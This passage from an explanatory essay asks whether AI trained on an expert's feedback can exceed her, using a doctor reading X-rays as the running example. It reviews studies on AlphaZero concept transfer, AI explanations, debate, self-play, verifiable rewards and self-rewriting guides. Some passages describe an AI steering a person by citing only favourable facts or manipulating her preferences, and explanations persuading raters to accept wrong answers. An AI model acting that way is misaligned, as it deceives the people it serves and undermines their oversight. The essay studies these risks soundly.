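which means whenever p is above 5 per cent. The number 19 expresses what someone wants, and the AI has no better answer to it that the doctor could be holding back. If she insists on 19 where the AI had proposed 30, the AI can still outperform her by estimating p more accurately. Giving her the last word on the goal therefore sets no limit on how skilfully the AI can pursue it. The number should arguably come from the patient anyway, since expertise in reading X-rays does not tell a doctor how much a particular patient fears an operation.

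HAI-Co2 distinguishes hard constraints from soft ones, which could help separate the two kinds of dispute. Hard constraints are properties that any valid solution must have, such as that a program runs. Soft constraints make a solution more or less desirable, such as the program's length or how much memory it uses. In a simulation of a double pendulum, for example, the user should have the final say on the pendulum's colour but not on its physics. Without friction, the pendulum's total energy stays constant, so if the simulated energy keeps growing, the program is wrong even if the user likes it.

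However, Dutta and colleagues put both kinds of constraint into one utility function, which they define as quality as judged by the expert. Their rule, read literally, would let the user overrule physical constraints too. They probably don't intend this, since they also write that a solution must meet objective criteria of correctness however the partners reached it.

Many disputes are about both the solution and the goal. The doctor may want few biopsies because she overestimates how often they cause complications. The AI should then give her the correct figure, even though this may change what she wants. If she still prefers few biopsies, her preference should stand. The AI could still steer her by mentioning only the facts that favour its own view, so she would need some way to find out what it had left out.

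Carroll and colleagues' analysis cannot distinguish correcting a belief from manipulating a preference, because their model combines beliefs, preferences and emotions in a single state of mind. Suppose we replace Bob's conspiracy theories with new research that contradicts the doctor's outdated rule. She might score the AI −100 when it first mentions the research and +100 once she has accepted it. These scores are the same as Bob's, but most people would say the AI had helped her. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. Their most cautious proposal would nevertheless forbid the AI to mention the research, because the doctor as she is now would object.

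The two cases differ in whether what the AI says is true, and biopsies can show whether the research is right. No such test exists for a dispute purely about what people want, so it is safer for the person to have the last word. Sometimes nobody can check a factual dispute in time, for instance when a patient is too ill for a biopsy. The hospital could then look at who was right in similar disputes that a later test settled. In the example above, that record would favour the AI by 14 to 6, but it would be little help with a disease that neither of them had seen before.

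## Having the AI explain its reasoning to the expert

A doctor who overrules a correct AI because of an outdated rule will probably do the same with the next patient, and these repeated mistakes limit how good an AI trained on her feedback can become. If the AI explained why the rule was wrong, she might stop making the mistake, which would raise that limit.

But an explanation can also do harm if it only makes the AI's answer sound more convincing, because the doctor then accepts more wrong answers as well as more right ones. A good explanation gives her something to check, such as a clinical trial she can look up or a spot on the X-ray she can examine again.

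### Finding new ideas inside AlphaZero

The most favourable evidence comes from chess. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, and it plays better than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and tried to teach them to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

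The program combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Each layer of the network turns the position into a long list of numbers. The researchers assume that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, v, for one layer. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results shows how strongly the concept is present.

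To find such weights, they started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. These positions probably call for something the program learned late in its training. For each one, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with continuations it had considered and rejected. They then calculated a list of weights, with as many zeros as possible, such that at every step t

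v · z(chosen, t) ≥ v · z(rejected, t),

where z is the network's list of numbers for the position reached at that step. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, which were 2, 5 and 1 in the chosen line and 3, 1 and 1 in the rejected one. The weights 0, 1 and 0 would give 5 for the chosen line and 1 for the rejected one, so the second number would be enough to tell them apart. The layers that the researchers searched for concepts have 16,384 numbers each. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality points the other way.

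Most of the concepts were useless for teaching, so the researchers applied two filters. One tested whether another AI could learn the concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

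The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and extracted the patterns that made up its responses to each set. They kept a concept only if they could always rebuild it more accurately from AlphaZero's patterns than from the same number of human ones. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both filters.

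A concept that passes the novelty filter is unusual in human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them, but some player may still have had the idea before. Schut and colleagues accept that a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones, such as giving up pieces for a long-term advantage.

One concept seems to combine several known ideas in an unfamiliar way. In a puzzle that illustrates it, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to its natural square immediately. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop, which provokes the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreats to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn leaves the opponent's king vulnerable, so in one continuation AlphaZero can sacrifice its queen. After seeing this line, the grandmaster called the move "clever".

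### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same study, gives ratings of 2700 to 2800 for three of them and 2600 to 2700 for the fourth. Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but without names or descriptions for the concepts. Finally, they solved four new puzzles per concept without help. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the rounds before and after the teaching, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

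| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

(For the fourth player, the published table gives 7 of 15, but the percentages in both versions of the study fit 7 of 16.)

Every player improved, and the share of solved puzzles almost doubled. The players did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error looks too small. For these results, which add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives at least 0.32. The gain may still be statistically significant, but it is much less certain than the published figure suggests.

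A larger problem is that the study had no control group. The grandmasters may have learned the particular concepts, or they may only have realised that the researchers wanted strange-looking moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think top players are less prone to it because they already look for unobvious moves. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's continuations for unrelated positions before trying the same final puzzles. The researchers made this comparison when the student was a neural network, but they had too few grandmasters to repeat it with people.

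The scores may also understate what the players learned. According to the 2023 preprint, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles and then chose another one, which counted as a mistake.

AlphaZero did not learn from the grandmasters' feedback, so the study does not test the ceiling claim. But it gives some reason to think that even experts at the limit of human knowledge can learn from an AI and apply what they learn to new cases without its help. If so, the expert's level is not a fixed limit.

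It is unclear how far this applies to the doctor. AlphaZero is so much stronger than any person that the grandmasters could safely treat its moves as correct. The doctor can't assume that an AI drafting X-ray reports is correct, and if its explanation is wrong, she may learn the mistake.

### Explanations that make people agree

Most AI explanations are much simpler than a course in AlphaZero's chess. The AI recommends an answer to a single question and gives its reasons, and the person decides whether to accept it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the reasons help.

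Many experiments have found that explanations from an AI improve people's decisions, but in those experiments the AI alone was more accurate than the person and AI together. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with an AI that explained its answers, while the AI alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often will improve their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them recognize when the AI is wrong.

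Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right 84 per cent of the time on the reviews and 65 per cent on the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and the rest saw an explanation as well. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or sentences that supported the answer, and for logic questions it was a short written argument.

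People working alone judged beer reviews correctly 82 per cent of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, their accuracy rose to 89 per cent, which counts as synergy. When they also saw an explanation of the answer, it was 88 per cent. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either.

The overall figures combine two opposite effects. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent even when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious mistakes taught them to rely on it less.

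If an AI is going to learn from the expert's decisions, these two effects do not cancel out. Suppose an AI proposes 100 diagnoses, of which 70 are right. Without explanations, the doctor accepts 80 per cent of the right ones and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 88 per cent of the right ones and 35 per cent of the wrong ones:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
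|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses accepted | 56 | 61.6 |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted | 6 | 10.5 |
| Diagnoses she judges correctly | 80 | 81.1 |
| Share of accepted diagnoses that are right | 90% | 85% |

Her judgements have become slightly more accurate, so a study that measured only her accuracy would report a small success. But the diagnoses she accepts now contain more mistakes, and an AI that learned to imitate them would get worse. Researchers have to report results separately for right and wrong answers, as Bansal and colleagues did, to find out whether an explanation helps people check an answer or only persuades them.

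People's opinions would have been a misleading measure of the explanations, which made more people find the AI's help useful without significantly improving their decisions. On beer reviews, 70 per cent of participants found the help useful when it came with explanations written by a person, compared with 57 per cent when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The gap was similar on the other two tasks.

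Bansal and colleagues also tried having the AI explain its top two answers. In a pilot study, this reduced the harm when the AI was wrong but also reduced the benefit when it was right. They then designed an AI that argued for both answers only when it was unsure. People agreed with it less often in those cases, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Working with an AI over many experiments

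The synergy in that study was unusual. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Moghaddam and Alipour report that it found people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision-making tasks.

The average covers very different situations. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google DeepMind researchers, cites the meta-analysis as showing that synergy is more likely when the person is better at the task than the AI, and also when the AI does only part of the task. Both conditions make sense. If the AI is usually right and the doctor can't tell when it is wrong, most of her changes will make its reports worse.

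The outlook for medicine is also poor. Moghaddam and Alipour cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which users and AI essentially never reached full complementarity, though the results depended strongly on the user's expertise and on how the two worked together.

These averages may underestimate what people could do with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reexamines the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis and finds that most gave people little chance to learn, for instance because nobody told them whether their decisions were right. Explanations were associated with positive synergy in studies that gave people this feedback and with negative synergy in studies that didn't. This may be because people who see the outcomes can learn which kinds of explanation to trust.

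The studies compared here differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show that feedback caused the difference. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues only partly fits that explanation. They told participants after every question whether they had been right, and they found synergy, but the explanations did not increase it. The reanalysis calls for experiments that vary the opportunity to learn. For the doctor, researchers could give two groups of radiologists the same explanations and show biopsy results to only one group.

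*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested explanations during fast teamwork. Over four sessions, 38 people played with an AI partner in a version of Overcooked, the cooking game Biswas and colleagues also used. The AI either gave no explanations or told the player what it was doing, in text or aloud. The explanations had no significant effect on performance, although players who received them showed some signs of improving faster.

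However, players felt less of a bond with an AI that explained itself aloud. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that a voice makes people expect a real partner, whereas this AI only reacted to the current state of the game. It could say it was fetching an onion and then do something else a moment later.

With so few players, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. It also can't show whether explanations help people check an AI's advice or persuade them to accept it, because the AI said only what it was doing, without giving reasons a player could check or a recommendation a player could wrongly accept. An earlier Minecraft study cited by Fernandes and Sardinha found that explanations of this kind helped novices but made experts perform worse, presumably by distracting them.

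### Critiques and debates

In the explanations so far, an AI defended its own answer or described its own actions. A developer could instead use a second AI to criticize the answer. People can miss serious errors even with unlimited time, as those checking summaries did in the study by Saunders and colleagues, so a rater may need to be told where to look.

Suppose 20 of 100 X-ray reports contain a serious error. An AI critic flags 30 reports, including 18 of the 20 with errors, and describes the suspected error in each. If the doctor rejects every flagged report, she catches 18 errors but also rejects 12 good reports. If she checks each criticism against the X-ray and is right 90 per cent of the time, she catches about 16 errors and rejects only about one good report. She could do this even if she would have missed most of the errors on her own, because examining one spot is easier than searching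 the whole image.

This only works if she checks. It also depends on the critic, since one that finds more real faults may also report more false ones. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues that describes this trade-off for CriticGPT, a model that looks for mistakes in code. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did not do better than CriticGPT alone, so this kind of help can improve a person's judgement without producing synergy.

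In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers, and a person who knows less than the models decides which is right. For example, one model might argue that a shadow on a patient's scan is a tumour because its edge is irregular, and the other that it is a scar because it also appears on a scan from five years ago. The doctor judging the debate can check the old scan instead of weighing up the whole case. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend when an opponent is trying to expose it.

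The results with people are mixed. Jain and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that debate helps only when the debaters have information the judge lacks. In two 2022 experiments by Parrish and colleagues, one-turn and two-turn debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Debate would be more promising in the case of the old scan, provided the doctor had not seen the scan and could look at it once a debater mentioned it.

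### Evidence without the AI's verdict

Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI's explanation help raters check facts and which parts mislead them. The study used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model, which carefully selected human raters had already labelled as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker broke each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. The researchers used the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of attempts that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

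The AI was right about 87.7 per cent of the sentences. Ordinary raters, recruited online and working without help, were right about 75.1 per cent individually and 80.6 per cent by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or less, the AI was right about only 60.5 per cent, while the raters' majority vote was right about 71.3 per cent. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's answer for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3 per cent, better than either alone.

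The researchers then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work. The table shows how accurate individual raters were on the 280 difficult sentences when the AI's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
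| Two full explanations arguing for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Quotations were the only form of help that made raters more accurate overall. They improved accuracy when the AI was right. Accuracy also rose slightly when the AI was wrong, though the rise was not statistically significant. Such a rise is plausible because a rater can read a quotation and reach a different conclusion from the AI.

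The full explanation was the most useful when the AI was right and among the most harmful when it was wrong. On sentences the AI got wrong, seeing its verdict alone did not make raters significantly worse, but seeing the verdict with the evidence and reasoning, or with a confidence score, did. This is strong evidence that giving reasons can persuade people of a wrong answer they might otherwise have questioned, even when they are warned that the information could be misleading.

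Moghaddam and Alipour similarly conclude from other work that explanations reduce excessive trust only when checking the AI's answer takes little effort compared with doing the task. For example, a quotation from a web page lets a fact-checker check an answer quickly. An AI that drafts X-ray reports could mark a spot as suspicious, or show an earlier scan next to the new one, and leave the interpretation to the doctor.

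This experiment tested a weak form of debate. Each side made one statement and neither could reply. The model had no training in arguing for both sides, and raters were given twice as much text as with any other form of help. They may have ignored it, which could explain why they made no more mistakes when the AI's verdict was wrong and did no better when it was right.

In a further round, the majority vote of raters who saw the quotations was right on 84.5 per cent of the difficult sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's answers on the other sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3 per cent, compared with 89.3 per cent when the raters had no help.

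Some of that two-point gain probably came from practice. The unaided raters worked in the first round of experiments, while the later round was open to people who had already taken part. When Jain and colleagues repeated the test with the same pool of raters, unaided individuals were right 82.7 per cent of the time, up from 75.1, and combining human and AI answers gave 90.3 per cent. They also chose the 62 per cent confidence limit using the same sentences they measured the results on, which may have made all the combined scores slightly too high.

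By then, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and raters did worse when they saw the AI's verdict and confidence than when they had no help. An explanation that improves a beginner's judgement may therefore make the same person's judgement worse later. If a hospital found that an AI's explanations helped junior doctors, it could not assume that the explanations would help senior doctors, or that they would still help the same junior doctors a year later.

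Jain and colleagues measured how good the ratings were but did not train a model on them, so they can't say how much more an AI would improve with better-informed raters. Their answer key also came from people, so it may contain false beliefs that the raters shared.

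## Letting the AI judge answers without the expert

Evidence and explanations can improve an expert's judgement, but an AI that learns from her ratings still depends on how well she judges. For some tasks, developers can have a computer check the answers instead of the expert, as DeepMind did with the board game Go.

### From human games to self-play

DeepMind built the first versions of its Go program, AlphaGo, by training a neural network to predict the moves of human experts, then improving it by having it play against itself. In March 2016, a version now known as AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a successor that learned from no human games. It started with random moves, and DeepMind gave it only the rules, which also determine who has won.

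Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain how it taught itself. Like AlphaZero, it combines a network with a search. The network gives every possible move a probability and scores the likely winner from −1 to 1, and the search tries out 1,600 continuations and arrives at its own probabilities, which usually favour stronger moves. The program picks its move from these. After the game, training brings the network's probabilities p closer to the search's probabilities π, and its estimate v closer to the result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Apart from a term that keeps the network's weights small, training minimises

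(z − v)² − Σ π log p.

Suppose the network rates two moves as equally good and estimates v at 0.2, but the search gives the first move 80 per cent, and the program goes on to win. The first part of the loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second part is 0.69 and would fall to 0.50 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. So the program judges its own moves, but the results of finished games keep correcting its judgement.

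After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. The network's design had also changed, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of learning without people. Silver and colleagues found that two of the design changes each added about 600 rating points. A larger AlphaGo Zero that trained for 40 days was rated 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee, so better design may explain much of the gap.

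Two other comparisons say more about the human games. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict experts' moves. It started out stronger than AlphaGo Zero and remained better at predicting what people would play, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. They also matched the larger AlphaGo Zero against AlphaGo Master, which used the same basic method plus human games and some hand-designed inputs. AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11. Its lead of 327 rating points predicts about the same result:

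1 / (1 + 10^(−327/400)) ≈ 0.87.

Silver and colleagues write that expert data may limit the performance of systems trained to replicate experts' decisions. The network that only predicted human moves is such a system. AlphaGo Master also started from human games, but it could learn from results too, and it surpassed the human level, beating the strongest professionals 60–0.

AlphaGo Zero also learned in an unusual order. It found corner sequences that professionals use, and later chose previously unknown variations over them. But it didn't learn "ladders", a kind of capture that human players learn very early, until late in its training. An expert rating its moves would probably have marked it down for mishandling ladders and for some of the new variations.

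### Training on answers that a computer can check

Mathematics and programming are the closest that language models come to Go's automatic scoring. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang and colleagues (a different group from HILA's developers) describe the method that DeepSeek used for its reasoning models. For a mathematics problem, it works like this:

1. The model writes several attempts, say eight, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
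2. A program extracts each final answer and compares it with the known one. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0.
3. Each attempt gets a score relative to the others: its reward minus the average reward, divided by the standard deviation.
4. Training makes the text of attempts with positive scores more likely and the text of the others less likely. It limits how far the model can move in one update and, as in RLHF, penalises large changes overall.

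If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right attempts score 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If only one attempt is right, it scores 2.65, so a rare success has more influence. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. A model therefore can't learn from problems it never solves, unless it samples more attempts or practises on easier problems first.

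For a programming problem, the reward comes from running the program against a set of tests. The rest of the procedure is the same.

Checking only the final answer can reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. One remedy, Math-Shepherd, scores each step by having a model complete the solution many times from that point. If six of eight completions from the third step reach the right answer, but only one of eight from the fourth does, the fourth step is probably a mistake. This method requires a known final answer but no human labels for the steps.

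A computer can also check an answer that nobody knew beforehand. A person might need several minutes to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633, but only seconds to check that 89 × 97 = 8,633. A program that multiplies the two numbers can judge any proposed answer correctly, even if it has no way to find one itself and no expert could have found it either. A proof checker does the same for much harder mathematics.

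### Which parts of learning still depend on people

A training signal can be automatic and still require a lot of human work. Yang and colleagues sort training methods into five levels by what people have to keep supplying. The last column applies each level to the doctor and her X-ray reports.

| Level | What drives learning | Possible use for X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | People provide an answer, preference or test for every task | The doctor labels each image |
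| L1 | A reusable judge applies standards learned from people | A reward model trained on her ratings scores new reports |
| L2 | Rewards come from outcomes, existing references, or the model's own confidence or consistency | Follow-up scans score the reports |
| L3 | The system also generates or selects its own tasks and environments | The AI creates practice images of the kinds it gets wrong |
| L4 | Model, rewards and tasks all develop together, while people set the aims and safety limits and keep independent oversight | An AI that runs its own training, with outside audits |

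L4 is an idealised end point. RLHF covers L0 and L1, because people first compare answers and a reward model then reuses their preferences. Mathematics training with an answer key starts at L0, because someone has to supply an answer for every new problem. AlphaGo Zero would probably be at L3 by these definitions, because its games produced both the practice positions and the results, and a new game needed no further work from anyone.

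The levels don't measure how capable or reliable a system is. Moving up a level also replaces the expert's errors with different ones. For example, practice tasks that a model invents may be invalid or too similar to each other. A more basic obstacle for a hospital at L2 would be that a follow-up scan may take months and covers only one patient, whereas DeepMind could generate millions of finished games in three days.

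### Mathematics results that experts are still checking

In work that computers can check, AI systems have now solved problems that experts had failed to solve. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presents ten results that solve long-standing open problems or make substantial progress on them. The results come with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

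OpenAI gave that figure for a much larger release in October. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an internal model, which OpenAI had given about 4,000 problems. The accompanying collection contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 per cent of the families and solutions of special cases for another 27 per cent. That comes to about 234 full solutions, or 6 per cent of the problems the model tried. This rate would be extraordinary for problems that had defeated professional mathematicians.

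It is less clear how much of the work will hold up. Of the 372 results, 42 per cent have a complete Lean proof, and people have to check the other 216 or so by reading the argument. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in research mathematics. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed the findings.

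Even when a Lean proof is complete, a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, because Lean checks only that the proof is valid. Suppose the problem is to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and someone mistakenly writes "odd numbers" instead of "primes" in the Lean version. The statement is then trivial to prove, and Lean will accept the proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

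In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a version in Lean that a computer could check. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean version did not match the written proof. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The result may well be right, but mathematicians who read the paper would not be studying the proof that the computer checked.

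In late October, OpenAI claimed another result, on the Yang–Mills theory in physics. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and a committee of five physicists is holding it back until they are convinced it is correct. Until outsiders can check it, it is weak evidence. Progress here is now limited by the experts' skill at judging, or at least by the time they have for it.

The machine-checked results are still good evidence that an AI can outdo experts on particular problems, if the formal statements are correct. They don't test the ceiling claim, because these systems did not rely on an expert's feedback alone. OpenAI's model presumably also learned from pretraining and automatic checks, and AlphaGo Zero had no expert feedback.

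### Models that grade their own answers

Software can't verify an X-ray report the way a proof checker verifies a mathematical proof. A follow-up scan may show whether a shadow was cancer, but not whether the report explained it clearly. For work like this, some developers let the model grade its own answers.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them, and trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as if a person had preferred the first to the second. Yang and colleagues describe several variations. One adds a further judge that compares the model's judgements. Another, for agents that operate a computer, judges success from screenshots rather than the agent's own claim, and gives a reward only if repeated judgements are unanimous. Many of these methods still begin with human examples or use prompts and marking instructions that people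 wrote.

Other methods dispense with the judge and reward an answer that the model is confident in, or one that it gives consistently. Neither property makes an answer right. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions many times each. On 70 of them it is right 60 per cent of the time, and on the other 30 it is right 40 per cent of the time. Its accuracy is

0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 54 per cent.

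If training rewards whichever answer the AI gives most often, the AI will end up always right on the 70 questions and always wrong on the other 30. Its accuracy rises to 70 per cent without any expert, which is a large gain, but more training of the same kind cannot raise it further. The AI also no longer hesitates on the 30 questions it gets wrong, so people lose a sign that those answers may be wrong.

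When the model grades its own answers, it is therefore limited by its own repeated errors instead of the expert's. This is an improvement if the model judges answers better than she does, but it may not. A doctor with different training would at least have made different mistakes.

*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites as background earlier studies of self-correction, which had mixed results. One found that models could improve many kinds of output by revising it without outside feedback. Another found that models often failed to correct their own reasoning. In a third, agents revised their written instructions after looking at their own attempts, and their accuracy rose at first, then fell within four rounds.

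### Thirty rounds of rewriting an expert's instructions

Guo and colleagues then ran a larger experiment of their own. They had language models rewrite skills written by human experts, the same kind of guide that SkillForge revised. In each of 30 rounds, a model received only the current guide, a one-sentence description of its topic, and an instruction to find problems and improve the guide. It had no tasks to try the guide on and no feedback. Each new version replaced the last. An agent running on the same model then used the result.

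The researchers tested six models on 760 logic questions, 1,100 medical calculations and 87 multi-step tasks from SkillsBench, which range from office work to science. All three tests have automatic scoring. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Test | Expert's guide | After 30 rewrites | No guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 40.2 | 25.7 | Not tested |
| Logic questions | 86.2 | 71.4 | About the same as after 30 rewrites |
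| Medical calculations | 89.7 | 78.7 | 81.1 |

All six models ended up worse on all three tests. On SkillsBench, the first rewrite lowered scores by 7.1 points on average, about half of the total loss. One model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, gained 2.3 points from its first rewrite, but by the thirtieth it was 11.5 points below its starting score. On medical calculations, the models would have done better with no guide.

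When Guo and colleagues repeated the whole SkillsBench test 16 times with one model, GPT-5.6-Luna, the rewritten guides did worse every time, so bad luck in individual runs doesn't explain the decline. Over 16 attempts at each task, the agent solved 63.2 per cent of the tasks at least once with the rewritten guides, compared with 75.3 per cent with the experts' guides.

To find out what the guides had lost, the researchers asked each model to write ten guides from the topic alone. They split the expert's guide into items, such as commands or rules, and counted how many of the model's ten guides contained each one. After 30 rounds, the rewritten guides kept 84.2 per cent of the items that appeared in all ten, but only 23.1 per cent of those that appeared in none. The models had kept most of what they would have written anyway and removed most of what only the expert knew. For example, a doctor's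 guide might warn that one of the hospital's scanners leaves a bright streak that looks like a scar. No model could know this from the topic alone, so at these rates the rewriting would probably remove the warning.

Guo and colleagues then put lost items back into the SkillsBench guides. Restoring the items that only the expert had supplied raised the success rate from 25.7 to 34.5 per cent, and restoring the other lost items raised it to 30.1. They conclude that losing the expert's distinctive knowledge caused much of the decline. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because by the study's counts about 1.8 times as many of the expert-only items had been lost. Even if all items were equally useful, restoring those would be expected to produce roughly twice the recovery.

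A second test avoids this problem. The researchers deleted nearly a quarter of the text from the original guides, removing the same number of words each time. Deleting only text the models would not have written lowered results by 4.6 points on average, while deleting only other text raised them by 0.6. This supports their explanation, although they tested only two models and ran each task once.

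The loss was even greater when the models rewrote the rules for customer-service agents at an airline and an online shop. The success rate of GPT-6.1-Sol fell from 72.6 to 18.9 per cent. This makes sense, because a company decides its own refund rules, and a model cannot work them out from general knowledge.

The experiment severely tests unchecked rewriting, but it doesn't test self-grading in general. A model that compared each new version with the old one and kept the better one might have stopped after the first round. The results show that, on average, the models lost more by discarding useful material than they gained by correcting or adding to it. Some changes may still have helped, since a rewrite might remove the doctor's outdated rule if her guide contained it.

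Guo and colleagues also used their finding to improve the guides. They kept the experts' text unchanged, but marked the items that the model would not have written and told the agent to follow those exactly. The SkillsBench success rate rose by 4.8 points on average, and all six models improved. The smallest gain was 1.1 points, or one task.

### How far to go without people

Weaker results on work that can't be checked are one reason to keep people involved in training. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue more broadly that developers should build AI that does research with people, not AI that improves itself alone. People would help choose the problems, design the experiments and analyse the errors, and would become more capable themselves. AI got better at programming once developers made that a target, so Weston and Foerster propose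 tests and training data for the skills of a research partner too.

Weston and Foerster contrast their position with that of Silver and Sutton, who expect AI to design and run its own experiments in fields like medicine and materials science. Silver and Sutton admit that this gives people fewer opportunities to step in. But the two positions are closer than Weston and Foerster suggest. Silver and Sutton still want some of the rewards to come from people, and Weston co-wrote *Self-Rewarding Language Models*.

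Weston and Foerster claim that working together will be faster and safer. The claim about speed depends on people having something to add. They say that humans and AI currently excel in different areas, which fits the finding that models discard knowledge only the expert had. In Go, however, the version without human games ended up stronger, and the average results of earlier experiments on human–AI teams are discouraging. Weston and Foerster also expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects, so people should have less to add over time. They offer no experiment that compares the two routes.

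Their claim about safety doesn't depend on people speeding up the work. If an AI pursues a badly chosen goal, people who take part in every step have more chances to notice and change course, and someone could accept slower progress for that reason. But those people must understand the work well enough to spot the problem, which can become hard, as with a proof of 1,147 pages.

A developer can make this choice separately for each kind of task. It would be reasonable to let an AI learn by itself where an outside check is reliable and easy to run, and to keep the expert involved where her knowledge is the only source. The doctor's assistant, for example, might train automatically on measuring shadows in images of known size, but need her approval for advice about treatment.

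### An apprentice that earns its autonomy

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose rules for making such decisions one skill at a time. Both work for Pheo, a company that is developing the system. An agent would have a separate level of autonomy for each skill:

| Tier | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Study how people work, without producing anything | Guides what it infers |
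| Sandbox | Write drafts that have no effect outside | Reviews every draft |
| Draft | Prepare work for actual use | Approves it before it takes effect |
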